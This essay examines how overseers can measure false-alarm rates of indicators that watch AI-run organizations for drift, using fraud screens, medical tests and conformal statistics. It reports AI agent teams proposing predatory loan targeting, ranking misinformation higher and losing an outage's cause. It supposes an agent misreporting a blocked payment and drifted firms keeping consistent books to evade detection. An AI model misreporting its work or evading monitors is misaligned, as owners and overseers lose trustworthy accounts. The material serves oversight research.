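Nobody appears to have measured a drift indicator's false-alarm rate on human-run organizations, but accountants have done something similar with fraud screens. The best known is the M-score, which Messod Daniel Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, developed in the late 1990s. It combines several measures from a company's published accounts into one score. According to *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, some of these measures capture distortions that manipulation leaves in the accounts, and others capture conditions that might lead a company to manipulate them.

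CFA Institute (2013) reports that, on a holdout sample, Beneish's model flagged 7.2% of the companies classed as innocent and missed 50% of the manipulators. The first figure, the false-alarm rate, depends partly on what Beneish wanted the screen to do. He estimated that manipulators lose about 40% of their value in the quarter they are discovered, while innocent companies earn about 2% in a quarter. An investor therefore loses about 20 times as much by holding a manipulator as by avoiding an innocent company, and Beneish chose a cutoff by counting a missed manipulator as 20 to 30 times as bad as a false alarm. A regulator with a small staff would have chosen a cutoff that flags fewer companies and accepted more misses.

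The rate also depends on which innocent companies are in the sample. CFA Institute distinguishes companies whose accounts simply reflect their economic results from those that manage their earnings within the rules, and it expects only the second kind to come near the cutoff. If 30% of innocent companies managed their earnings and all the false alarms came from them, the false-alarm rate would be 24% among those companies and zero among the rest. A reference group made up almost entirely of companies that don't manage their earnings would then make the M-score appear to produce almost no false alarms.

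Some of the "innocent" companies had probably manipulated their earnings too, since Dechow (2011) points out that many manipulators are likely to go unidentified. If 7% of the innocent group were hidden manipulators, the earlier estimate for securities fraud, and the M-score flagged half of them, its actual false-alarm rate would be about 4%. This is only a rough illustration, because the 7% comes from a different period and kind of misconduct.

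Even a false-positive rate of a few percent can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when fraud is rare. Beneish and Vorst, in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven fraud models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false positives for each true positive. They consider all seven too costly for auditors to use. For investors, only the M-score and, at higher cutoffs, the F-score provided a net benefit. According to an article from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, newer models nearly doubled the M-score's success rate but produced many more false positives.

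Beneish and Vorst could weigh extra detections against extra false alarms because some manipulators had been identified. Overseers can't make this comparison for drift indicators.

### What human archives can't reproduce

The M-score uses published accounts, which have much the same format whoever runs the company. A drift indicator may also use internal messages and logs, which probably look very different at an AI-run firm.

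An indicator that fires on a single suspicious item will raise more false alarms in organizations that send more messages. Suppose an indicator fires if any message in a month appears to conceal something from the owners, and it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. A human-run firm that sends 2,000 messages a month would have a 2% chance of a false alarm that month. An AI-run firm whose agents send 200,000 would have an 86% chance, even if its messages were just as innocent. Measuring the share of suspicious messages instead would avoid much of this problem.

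Log completeness directly affects the report-record gap, because a statement counts as contradicted only if the records cover the matter. For example, two faithful firms might each get 10% of their statements wrong for innocent reasons, such as rounding. If the human-run firm has records for only half of its statements, its expected gap is 5% and its chance of a false alarm is 4.8%. If the AI-run firm has logs for 95% of statements, its expected gap is 9.5% and its chance of a false alarm rises to 33%, because more of its errors can be checked against records.

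Speed could raise or lower the score. An AI-run shop may change its prices several times a day, so a report that gave the correct price on Monday morning may disagree with Monday evening's records. The auditor can avoid this false contradiction by comparing each statement with the records as they stood when the agent wrote it. On the other hand, AI agents might reconcile the ledger minutes before each report, whereas a human bookkeeper might get to it weeks later, which would make the gap smaller at AI-run firms.

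If a human manager sends the owners nearly the same report every month, it may mean that nobody is really examining the business, but an AI agent may repeat phrases simply because it writes that way. A style indicator that treats repetition as suspicious could therefore have a low false-alarm rate on human archives and still fire on most AI-run firms.

A false-alarm rate measured on human archives is therefore most useful as an early test. If an indicator fires on 30% of faithful human-run firms, it is probably reacting to ordinary untidiness, and its designers can try to fix that before anyone pays for a study of AI deployments. A low rate is much less informative, since the indicator hasn't been tested on AI-written records.

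### How controls change the score

Controlled AI deployments supply those records. Suppose a housing association has AI agents pay its suppliers and report to its board. Their permissions let them pay only approved suppliers, and at most $500 at a time. A staff member must sign off on larger payments and on every report. The system logs each message and action. An auditor still has to check the reports before anyone calls the deployment faithful, as with the charity whose trustees sign for each grant.

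A reference group needs many tightly controlled AI deployments, running on several models and in the sectors where the watched firms operate. Anyone building the group also has to account for the controls, because each one can change the indicator's score even if the agents behave no differently.

Narrow permissions usually lower the score because the agents make fewer difficult decisions and have less to explain. But narrow permissions can also raise the score. For example, an agent might try to pay a $600 invoice and report the payment as made when the system had blocked it, so the report would not match the ledger. With wider permissions, the agent would have made the payment and its report would have been true.

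Human sign-off can have a larger effect. Suppose that records contradict 8% of the statements in the agents' drafts, and the staff member corrects half of these before the board sees them. The contradiction rate falls to 4%, and the chance that a deployment exceeds the 10% threshold falls from 21% to 2.1%. The false-alarm rate that the overseers measure would then be about a tenth of the rate at firms without such a reviewer. But sign-off can also create contradictions. If an agent reports a payment as made on March 31 and the staff member approves it on April 2, the report and the ledger will show different months.

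Full logging mostly widens the gap, as with the two faithful firms. It might narrow the gap if agents can consult the logs when they write their reports, and agents might also write more carefully if they know that someone will compare their reports with the logs.

Some of these effects are fairly easy to remove. The overseers can score each of the agent's reports before the staff member edits it, while still requiring sign-off for payments. They can flag contradictions that involve blocked actions and compute the false-alarm rate with and without them. If the watched firms keep less complete logs, the overseers can delete the same types of records from the controlled deployments and recompute the scores.

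The agents' loss of freedom is harder to correct. Overseers could widen the agents' permissions in a randomly chosen half of the deployments and see whether the score changes. But wider permissions also give the agents more chances to drift, so the label "faithful" would depend more on the audit. If the permissions are widened far enough, the deployment becomes an ordinary AI-run organization, and there is no longer any special reason to trust it.

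Scoring both reference groups can show what an indicator reacts to. Suppose 4 of 100 human-run organizations and 12 of 100 controlled deployments set off alarms. The difference could be due to chance. If the two groups had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 6.5% of the time, and more often if deployments on the same model tend to set off alarms together. If the deployments' alarms fall from 12 to 5 once the overseers make their logs only as complete as the human archives, log completeness probably explains most of the difference. If the number stays at 12, the overseers should look at other features, such as speed or wording.

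### Organizations built from aligned models

An experiment by Shen and colleagues shows why it would be a mistake for a regulator to count an organization as faithful just because it is built from AI models that have been well tested for safety. Regulators may be tempted to do this because controlled deployments are expensive and developers already test their models.

The researchers gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to teams of agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal for a client. The researchers based each of these on an enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so the profitable approach was one that a regulator had alleged to be unlawful. The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director or cost specialist and communicated by email. The other two tasks were software projects in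 which a manager agent divided the work among coding agents.

A panel of seven AI models scored the proposals on business value and ethics. The ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The researchers ran the finished software and measured the results.

On average, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In one scenario, a bank wanted larger profits from consumer loans, and its most profitable customers were often poor households that kept refinancing. The single agent refused to target these customers, while the team proposed finding them by zip code and offering them automatic refinancing. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

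Across the ten consultancy scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams on the original scale of 1 to 7. Refusals received very high ethics scores, but they explain only about a fifth of this gap. After the researchers removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points.

People also rated 74 of the proposals, as a check on whether the AI graders were rewarding cautious language. The raters didn't know which system had written a proposal, and their instructions were to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72. The AI graders' averages for the same proposals were 0.42 and 0.85, a larger gap in the same direction. Each proposal had only one rater, a crowdworker with no special training in ethics, so the study can't show how often two raters would have agreed.

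In the transcripts, dividing up the work appears to have caused much of the problem. Agents with a narrow assignment, such as financial projections, contributed to a proposal without considering its ethics. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues often ignored them and sometimes stopped writing to them. Shen and colleagues note that human organizations fail in similar ways even when their members mean well, so a human-run reference group may show some of the same behaviour.

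The gap varied widely between models. With Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 (on the 0-to-1 scale) on the consultancy tasks and almost disappeared on a software task about treating sepsis, but it didn't shrink on the other software task, about recommending news articles. Claude Sonnet 4 had large gaps, similar to those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had no gap overall, because its single agents also scored low. Changing the organization chart had little effect across 90 sampled teams. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the size of the gap at a firm operating today is unknown.

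These results measure ethics rather than drift, so they don't show that teams drift more than single agents. In the loan scenario, the team did what the client wanted, while the single agent refused. If the client was the principal, the single agent was the one that departed from the client's direction. The experiment does show that a test of one agent can fail to predict what a team of identical agents will do, which is enough to rule out certifying an organization on the basis of its model.

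One pair of runs on the news task comes closer to drift. The written instructions required less than 5% misinformation among the 50 recommended articles. Misinformation made up 20% of the recommendations from the single agent's program and 88% of those from the team's. One agent on the team wrote documentation that described minimizing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they seemed more likely to be misinformation. Neither could see the other's work. An auditor who compared the documentation with the code would have found a contradiction that counts toward the report-record gap, even though apparently no agent set out to deceive anyone.

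### The same scenario with a team and with one agent

A matched comparison holds the situation fixed and changes only how the organization works. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an informal, single-author experiment of this kind. The experiment simulates Helios Field Services, a company with tickets, email, a billing system and five AI agents in charge of operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. An important customer, Clearwater Medical, has an outage, and evidence about its cause arrives over several rounds.

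In the reported run, the finance agent wrote that "release timing" was involved but left out a decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent worked from that summary and did not mention the decision at all, and the operations agent then updated the work order from the engineering version. By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause. The billing system showed a stopped clock, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle Clearwater to a credit and a review. All five agents had received the decisive evidence in the fifth round but kept the earlier account. A single agent given the same scenario and random seeds did not drift.

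Because the scenario and seeds were the same, the difference presumably came from dividing the work among several agents. But the post doesn't report the number of runs, and its author had searched for a scenario that would produce drift. In several earlier attempts the team had behaved well. For example, the agents stayed cautious when the scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie, and they behaved like a group editing a single memo when they all shared one document. The result shows that a team can fail where a single agent succeeds, but not how often that happens. The episode was also too short to count as organizational drift.

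The simulation is more promising for building a reference group. The author knows when the outage began and ended, so he can check the company's conduct against facts that the agents can't alter. His unsuccessful attempts may be the most useful runs for measuring false alarms, because the teams in them exchanged messages, updated records and still kept the clock correct. Any alarm on those runs would be false. Single-agent runs are less useful because they contain no messages between colleagues, so they can't be used to test whether ordinary coordination triggers the indicator.

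The Helios run also shows that an audit's result can depend heavily on what counts as a record. The official records agreed with one another, so a report based on them would have produced almost no gap. But the reasons the agents wrote down when they changed the clock contradicted the change. An auditor who included those reasons among the records could have found the error.

### False-alarm rates on single samples of AI conduct

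*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest current measurements of false alarms on benign AI conduct. It tested 22 language models as monitors, which read a task and an AI system's response and decide whether the response contains misbehaviour. Each of the 1,505 tasks has one misbehaving and one benign response, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign responses that a monitor flags.

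The researchers chose benign responses differently for each category. For programming tasks, they used secure code and paired it with insecure code for the same purpose. For some questions with known answers, they added a misleading hint and treated a response as benign if the model still answered correctly. For attempts to cheat on a task, two reviewers had to agree on the label. For harmful requests, they used the response that people had earlier judged the better of two. That response may still have been harmful, so some of the alarms counted as false in that category may have been correct.

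The table shows the overall false-alarm rates of four monitors with three kinds of instructions.

| Monitor | Verdict only | Verdict with quoted evidence | Verdict after labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 50% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 53% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 58% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39% | 36% | 29% |

Requiring monitors to quote evidence considerably raised the false-alarm rate for three of the four monitors, although the instructions also told them to be conservative. Yang and colleagues suggest that the requirement encourages monitors to read too much into the text. It also helped them catch more misbehaviour, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate falling from 15% to 7%.

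These are inexpensive models, and newer monitors may do better. Many of the tasks also included a deliberate temptation to misbehave, which makes them a harder test than the invoices and stock orders that make up most of a firm's work. The false-alarm rate on routine work could therefore be much lower.

The larger difficulty is that the benchmark measures false alarms on single responses, not on organizations. Suppose a faithful firm's agents complete 1,000 tasks a month, and a monitor wrongly flags 29% of them. An indicator that fires on any flagged task would fire every month, while one that fires only if the monitor flags more than 40% of tasks would almost never fire, since chance alone moves the monthly share by only a few percentage points. The same monitor can therefore give an organization-level false-alarm rate close to 100% or close to zero, depending on how the overseers combine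 its flags.

That calculation assumes every firm's work is equally easy to misjudge. Qwen3-4B, a small model, flagged 5% of benign responses in one category of questions and 51% in another. If firms' tasks differed that much, the 40% threshold would flag some faithful firms every month and others never. The false-alarm rate per organization would then depend on how many firms do each kind of work, so overseers have to measure it by scoring whole organizations.

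## Whether the measured rate holds for the watched organizations

A false-alarm rate measured on the reference group is useful only if faithful watched firms set off alarms about as often as the reference organizations do. Every use of the rate relies on this premise:

$$P(S > t \mid \text{faithful, watched}) = P(S > t \mid \text{faithful, reference}).$$

The overseers measure the false-alarm rate for the reference organizations but need the rate for the watched organizations. Adding reference organizations narrows the interval around the measured rate, but it doesn't bring the two rates closer together.

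### Exchangeability

For a threshold fixed in advance, the overseers need only this equation. Conformal p-values also require the watched firm's score to be exchangeable with the reference scores. If the scores are exchangeable, someone shown 100 reference scores and the score of one faithful watched firm, all unlabeled, has only a 1 in 101 chance of picking out the watched firm.

Exchangeable scores can still depend on one another. If all 101 firms run on the same model and it rounds figures badly, the gaps between their reports and their records will rise together, but no firm will stand out. The umbrella algorithm also requires the scores to be independent.

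Overseers could make the scores exchangeable by choosing some of the watched firms at random, auditing them and using the faithful ones as the reference group. If they use whatever faithful organizations they can find, such as human-run firms or tightly controlled deployments, they have to argue that the differences between these organizations and the watched firms don't affect the score.

### A different mix of organizations

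The measured false-alarm rate can fail to hold for the watched organizations even if the indicator works as designed and every label is correct. Suppose the firms are online retailers and building contractors. At faithful retailers, records contradict 3.3% of the statements in reports. At faithful contractors, the figure is 6.2%, because clients often dispute an invoice after the report has gone out. With 40 statements per firm and a 10% threshold, the false-alarm rate is 1% for retailers and 10% for contractors.

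| | Retailers | Contractors | Overall false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% |
| Faithful watched firms | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3% |

If 15 of 200 watched firms set off alarms, overseers who rely on the 2.8% false-alarm rate would expect about 6 false alarms and suspect that about 9 firms had drifted. At a rate of 7.3%, they would expect about 15 false alarms even if no firm had drifted.

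### Reweighting

Overseers who know each firm's type can correct for the mix. They estimate a separate false-alarm rate $f_k$ for each type $k$ in the reference group, then average these rates using the watched firms' shares $w_k$:

$$f_{\text{watched}} = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

In the example, this gives the correct rate, 7.3%. But the estimate is imprecise because the 20 contractors in the reference group of 100 now carry 70% of the weight. Its standard error is about 4.7 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of about 30 faithful organizations from the watched mix. Adding 20 contractors would make the estimate much more precise, while adding 20 retailers would hardly help.

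Strictly, the shares should describe only the faithful watched firms, but the overseers see only the mix of all watched firms. This matters little while drift is rare. If 20 of the 200 firms had drifted and all 20 were contractors, the false-alarm rate among the remaining 180 would be 7.0%.

Reweighting cannot correct for a type that is absent from the reference group. Suppose 10% of the watched firms are home-care agencies and the reference group has none. Reweighting gives each reference organization a weight equal to its type's share of the watched firms divided by that type's share of the reference group, which for care agencies means dividing by zero. If retailers and contractors make up the rest in the same 30:70 proportion, they contribute 6.6 percentage points to the overall rate. The care agencies could contribute from 0 to 10 points, so the overall rate is between 6.6% and 16.6%.

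A regression on features such as revenue and number of transactions would produce a single false-alarm rate for care agencies, but only by extrapolating from retailers and contractors. It would be more honest to publish the range, or to limit the claim to the types of organization the overseers have tested.

### Why very clean controls flatter an indicator

Reweighting also assumes that reference contractors score like the watched contractors that are faithful. They may not, because overseers tend to choose reference organizations whose faithfulness is easy to establish. Such firms probably have tidy ledgers, settled ownership and few disputes, so they lack many of the innocent conditions that set off alarms.

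Medical researchers have studied this problem since 1978, when David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein reported that a test's accuracy can differ between groups of patients. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, examined it in data on 1,781 women who had smear tests for cervical cancer. Some came for routine screening, and others had been referred to a clinic because earlier smears were abnormal. Every woman also had a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, and a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal.

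Among healthy women, the smear test gave a false positive to 6% of those at routine screening and 40% of those at the referral clinics. Combining the two groups gives a rate of about 10%, which is far too low for the referral clinics. If researchers had recruited healthy women only from routine screening, the test would have looked even better, with a false-positive rate of 6%.

Part of the difference arose because the people reading the smears knew each patient's history. When pathologists read the same smears without that information, the false-positive rates were 8% and 23%. The remaining gap probably reflects the patients themselves, since healthy women with earlier abnormal smears are more likely to have cells that look unusual.

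A regulator who watches firms because their owners have complained is in a similar position to the referral clinics. Most of the complaints may be unfounded, but even faithful firms that draw complaints will have more disputes and corrections than a reference group with spotless audits. The regulator should therefore look for faithful firms with messy records to include in the reference group, such as those that have just changed suppliers or lost a lawsuit, even though they take longer to audit.

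Elie and Coste call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect. They use "spectrum bias" for cases where the likelihood ratio also changes, so that the same result should change a doctor's opinion by a different amount in each group. For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. It was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the referral clinics when readers knew the history. Overseers can find spectrum effects on specificity by comparing types of faithful organizations, but they can't tell whether these are also spectrum biases without knowing the indicator's sensitivity for each type.

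### Separate rates for separate types

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, warn that a method can meet its average error limit and still have a much higher error rate in some subgroups. For example, the overall false-alarm rate can be 5% even if every firm of one type sets off an alarm, as long as that type makes up no more than one firm in twenty.

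Overseers can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each type, but then they need enough reference organizations of every type. The umbrella algorithm needs at least 59 for a 5% budget, so the 80 retailers are enough. With only 20 contractors, the tightest budget the overseers can promise is 13.9%.

Dividing organizations into finer types makes the shortage of reference cases worse. Wu and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no finite sample can give a guarantee for each exact combination of size, sector, model and age. They propose a compromise, a localized p-value that gives more weight to reference cases similar to the one being tested. It would compare a large contractor's score mainly with the scores of other large contractors.

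Localizing also helps when the mix of types differs, provided that firms with the same features have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the error rate can then exceed its limit. The bound depends on how sharply the relative frequency of types changes among the cases treated as similar. Defining "similar" more narrowly usually reduces the excess but leaves fewer reference organizations for each comparison. With 100 organizations described by five or six features, a watched firm may have hardly any close neighbours. Overseers would do better to choose one or two features likely to affect the score, such as sector and underlying model.

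### Antibody tests calibrated on old blood

The best-documented parallel comes from antibody tests for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Blood stored before the pandemic can't contain antibodies to the virus, so any positive result is a false alarm. *Seroprevalence of antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 in healthcare workers* reports that 18 studies of one test's specificity, covering 7,748 tests, generally used such blood. These samples are about as reliably negative as a sample can be, but laboratories then used the tests on people living through the pandemic.

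*Ethnoracial Disparities in SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in a Large Cohort of Individuals* uses almost the same procedure as overseers who have a reference group. The researchers took 274 blood samples from before 2020 and set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of those samples' scores. They then applied it to people in North Carolina tested between April and December 2020. Their statistical model allowed for uncertainty in the test's measured accuracy, but the old samples alone couldn't show whether uninfected people in 2020 would score the same way.

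A study in Ethiopia shows how hard a discrepancy can be to interpret. Gebrecherkos, Kiros and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal profile of antibody response to SARS-CoV-2 in patients with COVID-19*, evaluated several antibody tests on two groups of controls. The first group was 50 samples taken in 2017 from patients with other infections. The second was 100 samples taken in August and September 2020 from people who were not suspected of having COVID-19 and had tested negative by PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material. Two of the rapid tests, Canea and VivaChek, each gave no positives in the first group and eight in the second.

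One reading is that the false-alarm rate was higher in 2020 than in the 2017 samples, perhaps because more people had antibodies from other infections that reacted with the tests. A laboratory that had calibrated its test on the 2017 samples would then have greatly underestimated its false positives.

Alternatively, some of the negative labels may have been wrong. Gebrecherkos and colleagues point out that PCR can miss an infection. PCR detects the virus itself, so it can also be negative in someone who recovered weeks earlier and still has antibodies. If some labels were wrong, the antibody tests were right about some of the eight people, and the tests' true false-alarm rate is lower than 8%.

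Six of the samples reacted with four different tests, which Gebrecherkos and colleagues suggest may indicate cross-reacting antibodies. But a real past infection should also set off several tests, so the agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference between 0 of 50 and 8 of 100 could also be due to chance. The 95% intervals overlap, and a difference this large would occur about 5% of the time if both groups had the same rate.

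If an indicator never fired on archives from 2018 but fired on 8 of 100 current firms with clean audits, the current firms might produce more innocent contradictions, or the auditors might have passed some firms that had drifted. Outside evidence about the eight firms would help overseers distinguish between these explanations more than a larger archive would.

Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Serological Diagnostic Tests*, collected such evidence at a hospital in South Korea. At least one of six antibody tests was positive for 7 of 144 samples from before the pandemic (4.9%) and 27 of 455 later samples from people with no history of COVID-19 (5.9%). The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retested 33 of these 34 samples with a different method that measures whether the antibodies block the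 virus from binding to its receptor. Only one was weakly positive, and it came from before the pandemic, so that result was also false. The later positives were therefore probably false alarms, as labelled.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two rates were equal. The data are compatible with a later rate anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower to 5 points higher than the earlier one. The rates may also have been similar because both groups of samples were difficult for the tests. All 144 older samples contained antinuclear antibodies, which attack parts of the body's own cells and can cause false positives on these tests, and most of the later samples came from people with antibodies to other viruses. The earlier rate might have been lower if the older samples had come from ordinary healthy donors.

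Specificity was often fairly consistent across studies. *Meta-analysis of the clinical performance of commercial SARS-CoV-2 nucleic acid and antibody tests* reports little variation between studies for 53 of 69 pooled specificity results. It included only fairly precise results, so the consistency was not just due to studies being too small to reveal variation. But studies that all use stored blood can agree and still misjudge the rate in a new population. Organizations may also vary more than blood samples do, since a firm can change its bookkeeping quickly.

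### Thirteen control groups for one test

In April 2020, a Stanford team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 were positive. With so few positives, the estimated number of infections depended heavily on the test's false-positive rate. A rate of 0.5% would account for about 17 of the 50 positives, and a rate of 1.5% could account for all of them.

The team's revised report drew on 13 earlier studies of people known not to have had the virus. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) gives the counts, grouped here by result.

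| Control groups | Samples | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven groups combined | 2,412 | 0 | 0% |
| One group | 371 | 3 | 0.8% |
| One group | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| One group | 150 | 4 | 2.7% |
| One group | 108 | 3 | 2.8% |
| One group | 52 | 2 | 3.8% |
| One group | 31 | 2 | 6.5% |
| All 13 groups | 3,324 | 16 | 0.5% |

The Stanford team pooled the 13 groups, but their false-positive rates vary too much for that. The largest group had 1,102 samples and no false positives. If the true rate were 0.5% in every group, a group of that size would have no false positives only about once in 200 times.

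Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, instead used a hierarchical model, which gives each group its own rate and estimates how much the rates vary. If $\gamma_j$ is the specificity in group $j$, the model assumes

$$\log\frac{\gamma_j}{1-\gamma_j} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma),$$

where $\mu$ describes a typical group and $\sigma$ the variation between groups. If $\sigma$ is zero, all groups share one rate and combining them is correct. The larger $\sigma$ is, the less the existing groups reveal about a new one.

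In the preferred version of the model, $\mu$ was about 5.2 and $\sigma$ about 0.7, so about two-thirds of groups would have false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.1%. The estimated rate for the Santa Clara study, which had no control group in the model, was 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 1.3%. Combining the 13 groups into one sample would narrow the interval to between 0.3% and 0.8%. At a rate of 1.3%, the upper end of the wider interval, 43 of the study's 50 positives would be false.

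*Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) reached a similar conclusion. It widened the team's interval for the infection rate from 0.7%–1.8% to 0.3%–2.4%, mostly because the test's accuracy might vary between laboratories.

The hierarchical model still assumes that the Santa Clara study's rate comes from the same distribution as the other 13 rates. This requires the groups to be exchangeable, but not the people in different groups. To apply the model to drift, the overseers would have to believe that the watched firms differ from each reference group only about as much as the reference groups differ from one another. This assumption is easier to defend if the reference groups cover many sectors and models.

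Overseers also need enough reference groups to estimate how much the false-alarm rate varies between them. Gelman and Carpenter had 13 studies of specificity but only three of sensitivity. With a weak prior on the variation in sensitivity, the interval for the infection rate extended to 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive. A stronger prior brought the upper limit down to 2.1%. Overseers with two reference groups, one human-run and one tightly controlled, would have even less data on how specificity varies, so their prior would largely determine the answer.

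### Faithful organizations from the watched population

The overseers can get some information from the watched firms without auditing any of them. If $a$ is the share of watched firms that set off alarms and $\pi$ the share that have drifted, the faithful firms alone account for $(1-\pi)f_{\text{watched}}$ of the alarms, so

$$f_{\text{watched}} \le \frac{a}{1-\pi}.$$

Suppose 6 of 200 watched firms set off alarms, and the overseers are confident that no more than a fifth have drifted. At least 160 firms are then faithful, so the false-alarm rate is at most 6/160, or 3.75%, apart from sampling error. A large number of alarms would be much less informative, since it could result from either widespread drift or a false-alarm rate higher than the one measured on organizations known to be faithful.

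Measuring the rate directly requires some watched firms that are known to be faithful. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) reach the same requirement from theory in *Neyman-Pearson Classification Under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*. They consider a classifier that must keep false alarms within a limit on a target population, with extra data from a source population. Here the target is the watched firms and the source is the reference group. Earlier theoretical work on this problem assumed that normal cases look the same in both populations. Kalan and colleagues drop that assumption, and without it a rule that stays within the limit on the source may exceed it on the target.

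The procedure first uses labelled target cases to find rules that appear to meet the false-alarm budget and miss few abnormal cases. With few normal target cases, some of these rules will have passed by luck. The procedure then uses normal source cases to discard rules that raise more false alarms than necessary. Finally, it uses abnormal cases to choose a remaining rule that misses as few as possible. If the source is unrelated to the target, the result is about as good as using the target data alone.

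The method requires normal cases from the target. The permitted excess over the budget shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of these cases, so halving the excess takes four times as many. The procedure also uses abnormal cases, so overseers who have no confirmed cases of drift can't run it as designed. They can still apply its main lesson by auditing some of the watched firms.

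Auditors should choose watched firms at random, regardless of their scores, and judge each firm's faithfulness from evidence that the indicator doesn't use. If they found 59 faithful firms with no alarms, enough to verify a 5% budget, they would hardly need the original reference group. A smaller audit can still reveal a serious mismatch. If the reference group gave a rate of 2.8% and 3 of 20 faithful watched firms set off alarms, that rate probably doesn't hold for the watched group, since it would produce three or more alarms less than 2% of the time.

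### When the measurement expires

Even a reference group drawn at random from the watched firms becomes outdated. An AI-run firm's reports and records depend on its model, its instructions and the software its agents use. If the owners replace any of these, the firm may be just as faithful as before but score differently on the indicators.

Small changes in typical scores can matter because only unusually high scores trigger alarms. Suppose a new model summarizes ledgers more loosely, and the share of contradicted statements at faithful firms rises from 5% to 7%. With 40 statements and a 10% threshold, the false-alarm rate triples from 4.8% to 14.5%. A new accounting system that reconciles entries before each report could reduce false alarms, but the threshold would then be higher than the false-alarm budget requires, and the indicator might miss drift that a lower threshold would catch.

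A change to the indicator is easier to handle. If the overseers replace the language model that an indicator uses to compare statements with records, they can recompute every reference score from stored files. But when the organizations' own model changes, the stored files show only how the old model wrote. The overseers could give the new model the same invoices, messages and orders and compare its reports with the old ones. This replay would give a useful early warning, but it can't show how suppliers and customers would have reacted to different decisions.

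A reference group that stays in operation and receives the same updates gives better evidence. The overseers should compare its average gap before and after each update, because a change shows up in the average sooner than in the number of alarms. With 100 organizations and 40 statements each, a rise in the average gap from 5% to 7% would increase the expected number of contradictions from 200 to 280. If the statements were independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 14.

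The overseers can also compare each watched firm with reference organizations that used the same model version in the same month. An update that widens every firm's gap would then raise the threshold too, so faithful firms wouldn't all set off alarms at once. But if the update made all the firms drift in the same way, the higher threshold would hide the drift, so the overseers have to audit the reference organizations again after an update.

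A new audit may need another year of records, and the developer may replace the model again before the audit is finished. Owners could keep the old version until the overseers have measured the rate for the new one, but they would go without the new version's improvements, including any security fixes. If they switch sooner, the overseers can use a provisional rate from replays and from reference organizations whose audits are incomplete, with a wider interval than the number of alarms alone would justify.

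## What the false-alarm rate leaves unknown about missed drift and about alarms

Suppose the overseers have solved all these problems and know that exactly 2% of faithful watched firms set off an alarm at each check. They still don't know what share of drifted firms the indicator catches, so they can't say how likely a firm with an alarm is to have drifted. They can learn a good deal about that likelihood by counting the alarms among the watched firms, but very little about how much drift goes undetected.

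### Indicators that pass without detecting drift

An indicator that never fires can meet a 2% false-alarm budget, and so can one that flags 2% of firms at random.

The report-record gap could also meet its false-alarm budget and still be useless. If owners replace any agent whose reports contradict the ledger, the agents left after a few rounds are those whose reports match it, whether or not they do what the owners direct. A drifted firm could then have a gap close to zero.

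| Indicator | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0% | 0% |
| Flags firms at random | 2% | 2% |
| Report-record gap, if drifted firms keep consistent books | 2% | 0% |
| Report-record gap, if drifted firms misreport often | 2% | 90% |

The last two rows describe the same indicator with the same threshold, and the reference group has the same scores in both. The overseers could add thousands of faithful organizations to that group and still not know which row applies.

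Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for any score that can give different cases the same value, there are abnormal cases it flags no more often than normal ones. This holds even if the score's designer knows exactly how normal cases are distributed. The report-record gap reduces a firm's whole year to one number, so firms that behave very differently can have the same number. Some drifted firms might spend the owners' money on projects the owners rejected, yet have records that contradict their reports exactly as often as those of faithful firms. The indicator would flag 2% of them, the same rate as for faithful firms. A second indicator based on spending might catch these firms, but some other kind of drift would leave both numbers unchanged.

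The theorem shows only that such drift is possible. Real drifted firms might misreport constantly, and then the gap would work well as an indicator. But evidence for that has to come from outside the reference group. Le Lan and Dinh found that even a perfect model of normal cases can miss abnormal ones. Zhang and colleagues add that such a model can do worse than an inaccurate one when normal and abnormal cases overlap.

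### How strong the evidence from an alarm can be

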